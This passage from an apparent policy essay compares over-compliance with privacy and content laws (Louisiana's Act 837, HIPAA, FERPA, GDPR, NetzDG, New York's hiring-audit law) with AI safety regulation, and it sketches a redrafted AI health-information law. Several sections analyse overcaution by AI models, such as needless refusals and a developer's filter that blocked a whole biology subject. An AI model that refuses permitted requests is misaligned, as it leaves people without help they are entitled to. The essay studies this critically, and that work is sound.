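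The bans could still make individual schools over-cautious. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that New York officials said they would disable the AI features of 38 programs but did not immediately name the programs. If the AI in a program cannot be switched off, the city will remove the whole program. A principal who is unsure which programs the ban covers might drop a permitted one to be safe. Some translation and read-aloud tools now use generative AI (Klein, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). The city's policy protects necessary tools for English learners and disabled students, so schools that took these away would be doing more than the rules require, as the Louisiana schools did when they asked for signatures they did not need.

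### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

New York City's law on automated hiring tools had almost the opposite result. In July 2023, the city began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

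In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for candidates.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer makes the initial decision about whether its tool does so. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues named their study after this problem.

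The published audits were also suspiciously good. Auditors compare the rates at which a tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7, and American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Fear of one law may therefore have discouraged employers from obeying another, as with the Californian hospitals and the cancer registry.

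The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints to find offenders and had received only two in about two years.

Unlike a school that withholds an honour roll, an employer must pay to comply with this law. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and the fines for skipping it would total $100,000. On cost alone, the audit is worth buying only if the chance of a fine is above 20%. With about one complaint a year in a city with thousands of employers, most could reasonably assume their chance was much lower.

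## What do the data cases predict about AI safety rules, and where does the comparison fail?

Institutions tend to be too cautious about a strict rule only when caution is the easier course, as it was for Louisiana's school secretaries but not for New York's employers. In the three privacy cases, five conditions made caution easier: an unclear boundary, a heavy penalty or one that threatened individual staff, benefits that went mostly to other people, a rule that counted silence as refusal, and an easy way to stop or leave.

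The conditions did not always occur together. HIPAA's penalties were light for years and hospitals could not leave the market, yet many hospitals were too cautious. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, but each condition leads to predictions that researchers could check.

| Condition | Prediction for deployers | Prediction for models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear boundary | Products close to an undefined legal term change or leave, and return after an official ruling | Needless refusals cluster in subjects where the law is unclear, and fall after a ruling |
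| Heavy or personal penalty | Organisations restrict AI more where staff face punishment themselves | A model refuses more where its developer is liable for single answers |
| Benefits go to others | Schools and public agencies restrict AI more than businesses with paying customers | Free versions refuse more than versions sold to companies |
| Silence counts as refusal | People who ignore the paperwork lose access more often than people who object | Users who never prove their age or profession get the strictest setting |
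| Cheap exit | Small markets lose products before large ones | Developers switch off whole subjects instead of refining their filters |

Developers' responses to Illinois's therapy law fit the prediction about unclear boundaries. Ash left the state, Earkick changed its wording and other developers waited, much as Louisiana's parishes had drawn different conclusions from one statute. A court ruling on what counts as therapy would be a better test. If the court allows products like Ash and the company still stays away, uncertainty was probably not its main reason for leaving. The evidence on models suggests that their caution has a cause other than the law, because Anthropic put its broadest filter on biology and cited the danger of weapons.

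Companies' responses to penalties also fit the data cases. Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chats after wrongful death suits, whereas few New York employers posted audits under a law with fines of at most $1,500. But these companies differed in many other ways. The penalties in the data cases could also be harsher for individuals. A school secretary could be imprisoned under Louisiana's Act 837, but not under any of the main AI laws.

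Developers lose customers when their models refuse too much, which may be why Anthropic retrained its biology filter within months, whereas a school district that bans AI loses no fees. If this financial pressure matters, excess caution will last longest in schools, clinics and public agencies. The school bans in New York and Los Angeles are consistent with that, though both districts gave other reasons.

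New York's high schools must apply to use approved AI tools, and Anthropic loosens its biology limits only for scientists it has vetted. In both cases, anyone who doesn't apply gets the strict rules. Judging by Louisiana's scholarship forms, schools with few office staff and scientists at small institutions are the most likely to be left with those rules. Neither New York nor Anthropic seems to have published figures that would show whether this happens.

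Ash could block a single state at little cost, but the EU is a harder market to give up. Google, Meta and Apple all delayed products there and then launched them, although those disputes concerned privacy and competition law. For a model, the closest equivalent to leaving a market is refusing to answer questions on a whole subject. Anthropic's first biology filter for Fable 5 did roughly this, so a developer can be tempted to withdraw from a subject even without a legal threat, if it loses little by doing so.

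### When is a refusal worth it?

A leaked team roster could lead a violent father to his daughter, while an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could endanger thousands of people. To see why the size of the harm matters, suppose one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind comes from someone who will misuse the answer, and a good answer is worth $10 to each of the others. Answering 10,000 of these requests produces about $100,000 of benefit and one misuse. Refusing them all is right only if that misuse does more than about $100,000 of harm.

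Now suppose the firm must pay for all the harm but receives only a tenth of the benefit, through its fees. It gains about $10,000 from answering the 10,000 requests, so it refuses once the harm exceeds that amount. Its refusals are excessive when the harm is between about $10,000 and $100,000.

| Harm from one misuse | Best for society | Best for the firm | Effect on society of the firm's choice, per 10,000 requests |
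|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Answer | Answer | Gains about $95,000 |
| $50,000 | Answer | Refuse | Forgoes about $50,000 |
| $500,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Avoids a loss of about $400,000 |

In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *b* the value of a good answer, *α* the firm's share of the benefit and *β* its share of the harm. The firm refuses when the harm *H* satisfies

*H* > (*α*/*β*) · *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*

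Society as a whole bears all of the harm and receives all of the benefit. The firm refuses too readily if its share of the harm is larger than its share of the benefit.

A catastrophe changes the answer. If one misuse would do $10 billion of harm, refusing is right even when only one request in 500 million is harmful, because each answer then carries an expected harm of $20 and is worth $10. Society breaks even at about one in a billion. But a firm worth $100 million cannot pay for $10 billion of damage. It stands to lose 1% of the harm while it collects 10% of the benefit, so it keeps answering until about one request in 100 million is harmful, which is ten times the rate at which it should stop. A firm can therefore refuse too much where the harm is moderate and too little where it is catastrophic. (In practice, nobody knows the true rate for such rare events, so both the firm and its regulator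 would be guessing.)

A firm can also treat requests differently according to their risk. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, each misuse does $50,000 of harm, and a filter flags 90,000 requests, including 90 of the harmful ones. One in 1,000 flagged requests is harmful, and both society and the firm do better if the model refuses them. Only one in 91,000 of the remaining requests is harmful, so the firm's own threshold rises to about $91,000 and it answers, as it should. In this example, a better filter removes the excessive refusals without any change in the law or in who pays.

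### Where AI differs from school and hospital records

Each Louisiana school board decided for itself, so a cautious board in Concordia Parish did not stop St. Landry Parish from publishing honour rolls. Anthropic's biology filter applied to everyone who used Fable 5. A developer's mistake affects far more people than a school board's, but the developer can correct it for all of them in one update. In Louisiana, by contrast, at least one district was still asking for unnecessary signatures in 2026.

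Refusals are easy to count, so a researcher could test a law's effect by sending a model the same 10,000 harmless prompts from a state with a strict law and from a state without one. If the model refused 1% of them in both states, each run would produce about 100 refusals, and chance would rarely make the two counts differ by more than about 28. A true rate of 1.5% in the strict state would produce about 50 more refusals, well above that range. If the researcher found no difference, the developer might be applying the strictest state's rules everywhere. Running the test both before and after the law took effect would help rule that out.

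A patient cannot get her scan results from a hospital that never scanned her, but someone whose question Claude refuses can try another company's model or download an open-weight one. A needless refusal therefore does less damage, but a justified refusal also prevents less harm, since a person who wants to do harm can switch too. In the calculation above, *b* should include only the value a user loses by going elsewhere, and *H* only the harm the user could not have done with another model's help. Pupils on school devices and patients using a clinic's chatbot often can't switch, which is another reason to expect the worst effects among deployers.

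What a law requires also matters. Act 837 required withholding names, but refusing to answer a question about a child's fever does not help a company comply with a reporting law such as California's SB 53. If the comparison with privacy law holds, needless refusals should rise after laws that make companies liable for particular answers, and hardly at all after laws that require plans and reports.

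### Germany's law on illegal posts

In 2017, critics of Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, made a forecast much like the ones now common about AI. The law covered commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. From January 2018, a network that received a complaint about a post had to remove it within 24 hours if it was obviously illegal, and generally within a week if it was illegal but less clearly so. The offences included insult, defamation and incitement to hatred. Fines for systematic failures could reach €50 million, but the law set no fine for removing a lawful post.

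Six digital rights groups and industry associations warned the European Commission in EDRi's *Germany’s Draft Network Enforcement Law is a threat to freedom of expression* (2017) that the draft's short deadlines and "draconian sanctions" would lead companies "to simply take reported content down". Article 19 (2017), a free-expression group, thought the law's unclear terms made excessive deletion more likely. Their reasoning relied on an unclear boundary, a heavy penalty and benefits that went to others.

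The networks removed only a minority of the items that users reported. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed 27% of the 214,827 items reported under the law, Facebook 21% of 1,704, and Twitter 11% of about 265,000. Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany’s NetzDG*, concluded that the law had not produced a policy of "take down, ask later". The German government's 2020 evaluation, published by the Bundestag, put the average removal rate at about 20% and found no sign of excessive blocking.

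But a low removal rate does not show that the networks removed the right posts. Suppose users report 100 posts and a network removes 20. If only five of the 100 were illegal, at least 15 of the removed posts were lawful. If 40 were illegal, the network left at least 20 illegal posts online. The government acknowledged in its evaluation that the available data could not show the quality of the decisions.

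The networks' own rules also make it harder to tell how much the law affected removals. YouTube attributed 27.7% of its removals after NetzDG complaints to the law in early 2018 and 2.5% in late 2020, according to the Bundesregierung's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government's answer to parliamentary questions. YouTube removed the rest for breaking its community standards. It might have removed those posts without the law, or the law might have encouraged it to write and apply stricter standards. An evaluation for the justice ministry said claims of systematic overblocking were speculation unless someone examined the posts themselves, while a rival study found signs of overblocking. Griffin, in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, notes that both sides cited the same removal rates.

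In *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) examined 800 posts that an unnamed, medium-sized German platform deleted in early 2019. Moderators had given a legal reason for deleting 29, and the researchers judged 26 of those lawful. In a separate sample of 800 posts of all kinds, they found five illegal ones that the platform had left up. Some posts deleted as illegal gave advice on buying shoes or a computer, which looks more like carelessness than fear of a fine. The study doesn't link the mistakes to NetzDG, but it shows how hard the legal judgement could be. Some posts took the researchers more than half an hour, and the two coders usually disagreed about why a post was illegal even when they agreed that it was.

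For *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech compared countries by tracking comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels for two weeks in 2023 and having legal experts assess the deleted ones. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were lawful. In Sweden, where NetzDG did not apply, the figure was 94.6% on both, so the German figures are not strong support for the law's critics. Most comments are lawful, so almost any careless or routine deletion will produce a high figure. The researchers also could not tell whether the network, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment.

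Other studies found that the law reduced hate speech. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres, 2021) found that German tweets about migration became less hateful, while tweets on other subjects did not change. If the law had made Twitter or its users more cautious in general, tweets on other subjects would probably have changed too. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz) also found that posts became less hateful, and that hate crimes against refugees fell slightly. We can't tell from either result how many lawful posts about migration disappeared.

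The prediction that networks would delete almost everything users reported was wrong, but the milder prediction that they would remove more lawful posts in doubtful cases remains unsettled. The critics may also have helped prevent the outcome they predicted, because the final law was milder than the draft they attacked. Lawmakers dropped a duty to stop illegal material from reappearing and made clear in the adopted text that a single wrong decision would not bring a fine. The known fines mostly concerned procedure. Griffin describes two against Facebook, for steering users away from the NetzDG complaint form and for leaving complaints out of its reports. Germany also fined Telegram €5.125 million for lacking reporting channels and a German legal agent, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced NetzDG in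 2024.

This suggests that the threat of large fines for systematic failures will not make AI developers start refusing every doubtful request. A law that fined them for each bad answer would be closer to what the German critics feared.

### Does the argument serve industry?

A company that dislikes a rule can always predict that the rule will backfire. Two of the six groups that signed the letter about NetzDG represented technology companies. Echikson and Knodt attribute the loss of the duty to stop re-uploads to industry lobbying, and they cite a study of Islamic State videos on YouTube in which 91% had been uploaded more than once. If they are right, fear of excessive removal helped to keep terrorist videos online. (The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, conducted the video study, supported their research and employed Knodt.)

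AI companies are in an even better position to use the argument because they can cause the harm they predict, as Ash arguably did in Illinois. A developer decides how often its model refuses and what to tell lawmakers about why. Outsiders can rarely disprove its explanation because they don't know what the model would have done without the law. Much of the caution documented so far came from companies' own policies, and New York's hiring law prompted little visible action from employers. Legislators who weaken a bill to prevent needless refusals could therefore give up protection without getting many more answers from models.

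The argument is also weakest for the most dangerous requests. A firm that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe already has too little reason to refuse them, so a rule that makes it more cautious about weapons may correct its incentives instead of distorting them.

Groups outside industry make the argument too. The other four signatories of the letter were digital rights groups, and Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that many human rights and media freedom organisations had opposed NetzDG since the first draft. Müller and Schwarz (2025), who credit the law with reducing hatred, still say in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* that moderation rules must be clear and narrow to limit the cost of compliance. The families who later had to apply for food benefits because of Louisiana's law had no lobbyists in 2014 to warn about a programme that did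 not yet exist.

A warning about a rule deserves more weight if it identifies the clause at fault, the lawful conduct that will stop and the people who will be harmed. Critics of Act 837 could have done this by pointing out that its exceptions left out welfare agencies. An AI developer can provide stronger evidence by measuring its model's false refusal rate before and after a rule changes. Anthropic published no such comparison for the filter it tightened under government pressure in June 2026. Lawmakers have good reason to discount a company's warning about needless refusals if the company withholds such figures.

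## Do clearer rules and protection for honest mistakes reduce excessive caution?

Lawmakers who want less needless caution can often keep a rule and change how it is written or enforced. There are seven common ways to do this, and each gives up some protection.

| Device | Cause of caution it addresses | Cost in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition with worked examples | Doubt about where the limit lies | Harmful conduct just outside the definition becomes lawful |
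| List of permitted uses | Doubt, and the work of justifying each decision | Nobody has to weigh the unusual case |
| Mental-state requirement | Fear of punishment for an honest mistake | Some careless offenders escape |
| Graduated penalty | Fear of a heavy penalty for a near miss | Small violations become cheap |
| Safe harbour | Fear that someone will judge the decision with hindsight | Institutions follow the listed steps and overlook other dangers |
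| Official answers to questions | Misreadings and exaggerated advice | A mistaken answer can permit harm |
| Threshold for small bodies | Compliance costs that make leaving cheaper | Customers of small bodies get less protection |

Governments have tried most of these devices on privacy rules, but few researchers seem to have measured the results.

### What a college may tell parents

In April 2007 a student at Virginia Tech, Seung Hui Cho, killed 32 people and himself. According to Education Week's *Federal News in Brief* (2009), faculty members had been concerned about his behaviour but worried that FERPA, the federal student-records law, barred them from speaking to his parents. FERPA covers a school's records, so professors were free to describe what they had seen in class, and any who kept quiet about that for fear of the law were over-complying.

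The privacy rules gave an administrator with Cho's file some reason to hesitate. FERPA let colleges release records in a health or safety emergency, but *New Privacy Regulations Issued for Educational Institutions*, published by Mondaq, notes that colleges had to interpret "emergency" narrowly. The Department of Education's 2008 regulations, *Family Educational Rights and Privacy*, removed that requirement. A college may now consider all the circumstances, and if it finds an "articulable and significant threat" to anyone's health or safety, it may disclose records to whoever needs them to protect people.

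The department also promised not to substitute its own judgement for the college's, as long as the college had a rational basis for its decision given what it knew at the time. A dean who warns a student's parents has therefore not broken the rule just because the student turns out to be harmless. The college must record the threat it saw and the people it told, according to Campus Safety's *DOE Releases FERPA Guidance*. This leaves students with less protection when deans misjudge them, because a "rational basis" is an easy test to pass. Some students may also tell a college less if they think it will ring their parents.

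Nobody appears to have counted how often colleges warned parents before and after the change. Many colleges were also setting up threat assessment teams then, so even a clear rise in warnings would be hard to attribute to the new wording.

The department did not think clearer wording would be enough. In an explanation of the rule, republished by Gilfus Education Group, it said it "remains concerned" that some schools wrongly believed FERPA kept them from sharing information with parents. Stetson University's *Issues of New FERPA Regulations* points out that FERPA also lets a college share records with parents who claim the student as a dependent for tax purposes. This permission does not require an emergency, but a professor who had never heard of it could not use it.

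### Weighing the interests in advance

A company that relies on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR must weigh its purpose against the interests of the person whose data it uses. Vienna's council landlord planned to take the names off every doorbell, which avoided that sort of weighing. The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, no longer requires this weighing for certain purposes.

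The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a seventh legal ground for using personal data, the "recognised legitimate interest", according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). The Act lists purposes such as protecting vulnerable people, preventing crime and responding to emergencies. Wiggin's *Recognised Legitimate Interest* explains that organisations don't have to balance interests for these purposes because the law has, in effect, already done so.

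Suppose a football club suspects that someone is hurting one of its young players at home and wants to tell the local council. The club could probably have done so lawfully before the Act, but a volunteer might have had to weigh the child's safety against the parents' privacy and be ready to defend the decision. Under the new ground, the club asks only whether sharing the information is necessary to protect the child, although medical details need a further legal ground. But this also means the club no longer has to consider how a report would harm an innocent parent, even if its suspicion is weak.

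The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), said the changes would give organisations "more confidence to use personal information in the public interest". The ICO's *Consultation on our draft recognised legitimate interest guidance* reports 57 responses, 40 from organisations and none from academics or researchers. The new recognised legitimate interest ground came into force on 5 February 2026, but the final guidance was not published until 23 March, so a cautious organisation had reason to wait more than six weeks for it. There is no good evidence on whether charities and clubs now share more personal information.

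A rule that HHS published in November 2026 added a similar permission to HIPAA. Without the patient's authorization, hospitals and insurers may now share a patient's information with social services agencies, community organisations and home-care providers to coordinate that patient's care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, gives the example of a diabetic patient who misses appointments because of a housing problem. The insurer's care manager needs to speak to the housing agency, and Gayed considers the old law ambiguous about whether that was allowed.

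Louisiana needed an exception like this to Act 837 when it wanted to send families food benefits. But HIPAA does not bind most housing agencies, so a patient's information loses HIPAA's protection once they receive it. Hospitals can also still refuse to share it. They have long been allowed to speak to relatives involved in a patient's care, but the American mental health charity NAMI tells families on its help page *My loved one is receiving mental health treatment* that many hospitals still want the patient to sign a release. Some states have stricter laws on psychiatric care, so not all of those hospitals are over-complying.

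A narrower definition goes further than a list, because it takes whole activities outside the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person it described. A university that held coded medical records without the key could use them without having to work out which parts of the GDPR applied. An advertising company that recognised a browser but did not know its owner's name might try to claim the same freedom. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

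### Protection for people who meant well

When the pandemic closed doctors' surgeries in March 2020, many doctors wanted to see patients by video. HIPAA normally requires a doctor to have a privacy contract with any company that handles patients' information, and doctors using FaceTime had no such contract with Apple. HHS announced that it would not penalise health-care providers who broke HIPAA's rules while providing telehealth in good faith. The promise covered everyday apps such as FaceTime and Skype, and any kind of treatment, according to the American Hospital Association's *OCR eases HIPAA telehealth enforcement COVID-19 emergency* (2020).

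Video appointments became far more common that spring, but the increase doesn't show how much the threat of penalties had held doctors back. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had also begun paying for many more of them, and patients were afraid of waiting rooms. Doctors who avoided FaceTime before the pandemic weren't necessarily over-complying either, since using it without a contract broke the rule. HHS suspended part of a rule that had become too strict for the circumstances.

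Morrison Foerster's *OCR FAQs on Telehealth Remote Communications COVID-19* (2020) reports that HHS would impose no penalty even if someone intercepted a patient's information during a good-faith video appointment, so patients bore the risk of interception. HHS limited the waiver to telehealth, and in 2023 it gave doctors a transition period before enforcing the rules again (HHS's *Notice of Expiration of Certain Notifications of Enforcement Discretion*). A temporary waiver suits an emergency, but a hospital deciding whether to build a permanent service around it has to consider what happens when the waiver ends.

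In January 2021, HHS proposed a permanent good-faith standard for some ordinary disclosures. HIPAA lets a doctor speak to an unconscious patient's family if the doctor's "professional judgment" is that this would be best for the patient. The proposal would require only a good-faith belief that the disclosure was in the patient's interest, as Hall Render's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Standards for Health Care Claims Attachments and Electronic Signatures* (2026) describes. A receptionist might doubt that she has any professional judgment to exercise, but she could meet the proposed standard by believing in good faith that it is in a patient's interest for her son to know where she is.

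HIPAA lets a doctor disclose information to prevent harm that is "serious and imminent", and the same HHS proposal would have changed this to "serious and reasonably foreseeable". The HIPAA Journal gave the example of a patient who says he is contemplating suicide. If he names no date, a doctor may be unsure whether the harm is imminent, but it is plainly foreseeable. Both changes would also have protected some bad decisions. A receptionist who sincerely mistakes a violent husband for a worried one could pass a good-faith test even if she was careless.

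HHS took almost six years to finalize the proposed rule, according to Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, and hospitals have until July to comply. It is unclear whether the final rule includes the good-faith standard. Neither Gayed nor Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, lists it among the main changes at the top of their summaries, but those lists are short, so HHS may still have kept it.

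In the earlier worked example, an institution that expected the legal standard to be about 10, but was unsure of it, took 14.9 units of care to avoid a penalty of 100. If such a defence excused any shortfall of up to 3 units, the institution could take 3 units less care at the same risk of a penalty, so it would choose 11.9.

An institution that knew the standard was exactly 10 could exploit the same allowance and stop at 7. To prevent this, a defence should depend on what the person believed as well as on the size of the mistake. That makes the defence harder to use, because someone has to prove what a school secretary believed. If the secretary has to prove it herself, she may still prefer to send nothing.

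### Smaller penalties for smaller mistakes

Calfee and Craswell traced over-compliance to the sudden jump in the penalty at the legal limit. To see what happens without the jump, suppose the institution expects to pay *k* for each unit by which its care, *x*, falls short of the standard, *S*. It now minimises

*x* + *k* · E[max(*S* − *x*, 0)]

One more unit of care costs 1 and saves *k* whenever the standard turns out to be higher than *x*. The institution therefore stops adding care when

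P(*S* > *x*) = 1/*k*

| Expected penalty per unit of shortfall (*k*) | Care chosen under a vague rule (*s* = 2) | Care chosen under a clearer rule (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 11.0 |

At *k* = 2, the institution aims for exactly the standard it expects, however vague the rule is. This removes the surplus caution, but the institution will fall short of the actual standard half the time. That may be acceptable for team rosters, but it would be a poor way to regulate anything that could kill people.

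A graduated penalty also works less well when other people bear the burden of the caution. If care burdens the institution a tenth as much, the level of care at *k* = 2 goes back up to 13.3 units, compared with 16.5 under a flat penalty of 100.

Real penalty schemes are rarely so smooth. The HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026* describes a 2021 law that requires HHS, when setting a penalty, to consider whether the organisation followed a recognised security framework. People often call this HIPAA's "safe harbor" law, but a hospital that followed a framework could still be fined. The EU's AI Act caps most fines at either a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is lower for small companies. The GDPR uses whichever is higher, even for small companies.

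Lawmakers can also exempt small organisations from some duties. The GDPR excuses many organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, and in May 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the limit to 750, except for high-risk uses of data. The number of employees is a poor measure of risk, since ten people can run an app that holds the medical details of a million users.

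Such an exemption might not have kept the small American newspapers in Europe. In the earlier example, a local chain earned $50,000 a year from European readers and would have had to spend $80,000 to comply. If an exemption cut that cost to $20,000, the chain would have $30,000 left. With a maximum fine of $20 million, leaving would make financial sense if the chain thought the yearly chance of that fine was above 0.15%. If the maximum were $200,000, it could stay as long as it thought the chance was below 15%.

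### How much caution comes from liability?

All these measures depend on institutions becoming less cautious when their legal risk falls. The best estimate of this effect comes from American military hospitals. For decades, active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment there, but their spouses and children could. At civilian hospitals, all of them could sue. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares the treatment these groups received. It also uses the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

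Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, without measurably harming patients. In the worked example, by contrast, an unclear standard and a heavy penalty produced almost 50% more care than the law probably required. If the 5% figure is typical, lawmakers who remove liability completely should expect a modest change.

The true effect could be larger. Doctors in military hospitals treat both patients who can sue and patients who can't, and they may not change their habits from one to the next. Spouses who sue are also suing the government, not the doctor, so the study compares no liability with a fairly mild kind. A school secretary facing six months in jail might respond much more strongly to immunity.

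The comparison with schools and AI companies is also loose because a defensive doctor does too much, usually at an insurer's expense, while a defensive hospital clerk or AI model does too little. An extra scan can bring in revenue for a civilian hospital, which gives it a motive unrelated to lawsuits. An AI company usually loses something when its model refuses a paying customer, so it has its own reason to change once it is no longer afraid.

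### Guidance, checklists and rules that age

Official guidance costs little to issue, but it can fail to reach the person who decides. HHS had published a clear answer about sending test results to a patient's doctor, and lawyers were still meeting the same refusals in 2016. Guidance can also reach people and leave them worried. Louisiana's school boards had the attorney general's opinion in 2015, and some still required signatures because no court had to follow it. Websites responded much more clearly to a court ruling, abandoning pre-ticked consent boxes almost entirely within three years. (Removing a tick is also cheap.)

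An official answer reassures people more if the authority that gives it cannot go back on it. The Department of Education put its promise to colleges in a binding regulation. A legislature could forbid the state to penalise anyone who follows a written official answer. But regulators fear blame too, and an official who is bound by an answer may take months to give it or may simply advise against the conduct.

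Safe harbours carry a different risk, because an institution can complete every listed step and still ignore an obvious danger. HIPAA's safe harbour for anonymous records limits this risk by excluding hospitals that know someone could still identify the patient. An AI developer might similarly run a required safety test that it knows its model will pass, so a safe harbour should end when the developer learns of a danger that the test missed.

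Precise rules also go out of date. ChatGPT did not exist when HHS proposed its changes to HIPAA in January 2021, and by the time HHS published the final rule, Anthropic was filtering biology questions out of Fable 5. Even a rule meant to reduce burdens costs money to introduce. Gayed reports that HHS expects the final HIPAA rule to cost $784 million and save $798 million in its first year, so hospitals and insurers will barely break even that year.

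The UK avoids part of this delay by letting ministers add purposes to the list of recognised legitimate interests through regulations, which is quicker than passing another Act. This also lets a government reduce people's protection with less debate.

### Redrafting a vague clause

Suppose an AI law said that companies must not provide "harmful health information." A company couldn't tell whether "harmful" covers false information, upsetting information or true information that someone might misuse. Knowing the maximum safe dose of a painkiller helps a parent treat a feverish child safely, but a suicidal teenager could use the same information to learn how much would be dangerous. A company that faced a heavy fine for each bad answer might refuse all questions about doses.

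A clearer version could read:

> 1. Anyone who offers an AI model to others (a "provider") must take reasonable steps to prevent it from giving harmful health information.
> 2. "Harmful health information" means specific advice or instructions likely to kill or seriously injure a person who follows them.
> 3. Unless the user has expressed an intention to harm someone, a provider may let the model:
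> (a) explain a symptom, diagnosis or test result;
> (b) repeat the doses and warnings on a medicine's official label;
> (c) describe ways to make drug use less dangerous.
> 4. A model may always discuss suicidal thoughts without describing methods, and may always encourage a person to seek help.
> 5. The state may not penalise a provider for an answer if the provider honestly believed that its precautions were adequate, had tested the model for such answers and kept the results, and corrected the fault within 14 days of learning of it.
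> 6. Penalties apply to providers, not their employees, and must reflect the seriousness and number of the failures.
> 7. The regulator must review the examples in paragraph 3 every six months and answer providers' written questions within 30 days. The state may not penalise a provider for following the regulator's answer.

| What happens | Under the vague sentence | Under the redraft |
|---|---|---|
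| A parent asks how much children's paracetamol to give, and the model repeats the label | Doubtful | Permitted |
| A heroin user asks how to avoid infections, and the model explains | Doubtful | Permitted |
| A user says she wants to die and asks how many tablets it would take, and the model tells her | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The model misreads a label and doubles a child's dose | Forbidden, with a penalty possible | No penalty if the provider had tested the model and corrects the fault in time |

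The last row shows a drawback of the good-faith defence. A child could be seriously hurt and the state would collect no fine, although the family might still be able to sue for negligence. The defence also favours large companies, because a small clinic that uses someone else's model may not know how to test it. The regulator could let clinics rely on the developer's tests, but then a clinic that added reckless instructions of its own might claim the same protection.

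The exception for users who express an intention to harm someone creates new doubt. A teenager who jokes that an exam is killing her has expressed no such intention, but a nervous developer might train its model to treat the word "killing" as a warning. The regulator could settle that case with an official example and add others at its six-monthly reviews. But a school district that gains nothing from health questions could still block all of them on its pupils' devices, because the redraft permits answers but doesn't require them.

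## Can rules penalise or measure excessive caution as well?

The redrafted AI law would still let a school district block every health question, but a counter-duty would prevent this. American health care has had a broad counter-duty since December 2016, when Congress banned *information blocking*. HHS's *21st Century Cures Act* (2024), the rule that set the consequences for hospitals and doctors, describes information blocking as a practice likely to prevent or hinder the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban does not cover practices that another law requires or that HHS has exempted.

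### The American ban on information blocking

| Who the ban covers | What they must have known | Possible consequence | Complaints naming them by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of federally certified record software | They knew, or should have known, that the practice was likely to hinder access | Up to $1 million per violation, and loss of certification | 215 |
| Exchanges and networks that pass records between providers | The same | Up to $1 million per violation | 15 |
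| Hospitals, doctors and other providers | They knew that the practice was unreasonable and likely to hinder access | Lower Medicare payments for some, nothing yet for others | 1,062 |

ASTP/ONC, the HHS office that regulates record software, counted 1,336 complaints as possible violations, 785 of them from patients (ASTP/ONC, 2025). About four complaints in five named a provider (some named more than one party), but the million-dollar fines apply only to developers, exchanges and networks.

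A hospital that blocks information can lose three quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payments. A doctor in Medicare's merit-based payment scheme who does the same gets a zero in a category that usually makes up a quarter of the final score. Compliance Today (2026) notes that HHS has proposed no consequence for providers outside three Medicare programmes.

Providers are also harder to penalise because they break the ban only if they know that their conduct is unreasonable. The Miami scan centre would not send a patient's results to her doctor without a signed form. ONC's *Information Blocking Exceptions* (2024) explains that a provider may withhold records until a patient signs a form if the law requires one, and HIPAA did not. But if the centre's clerk sincerely believed that HIPAA required a signature, the centre would not have broken the ban. The knowledge requirement protects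 honest mistakes, and over-compliance is often one. A patient may be able to remove this defence by sending the provider HHS's published answer, because a provider that reads it and still refuses would struggle to claim that it didn't know.

The 2024 list contained nine exceptions. For example, a doctor may withhold information to prevent harm if she reasonably believes this will substantially reduce the risk and keeps back no more than necessary. A hospital that cannot feasibly meet a request must explain why in writing within ten business days. If a practice fits no exception, officials judge it on its facts, so missing one condition is not automatically a violation.

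### Thousands of complaints and no announced fine

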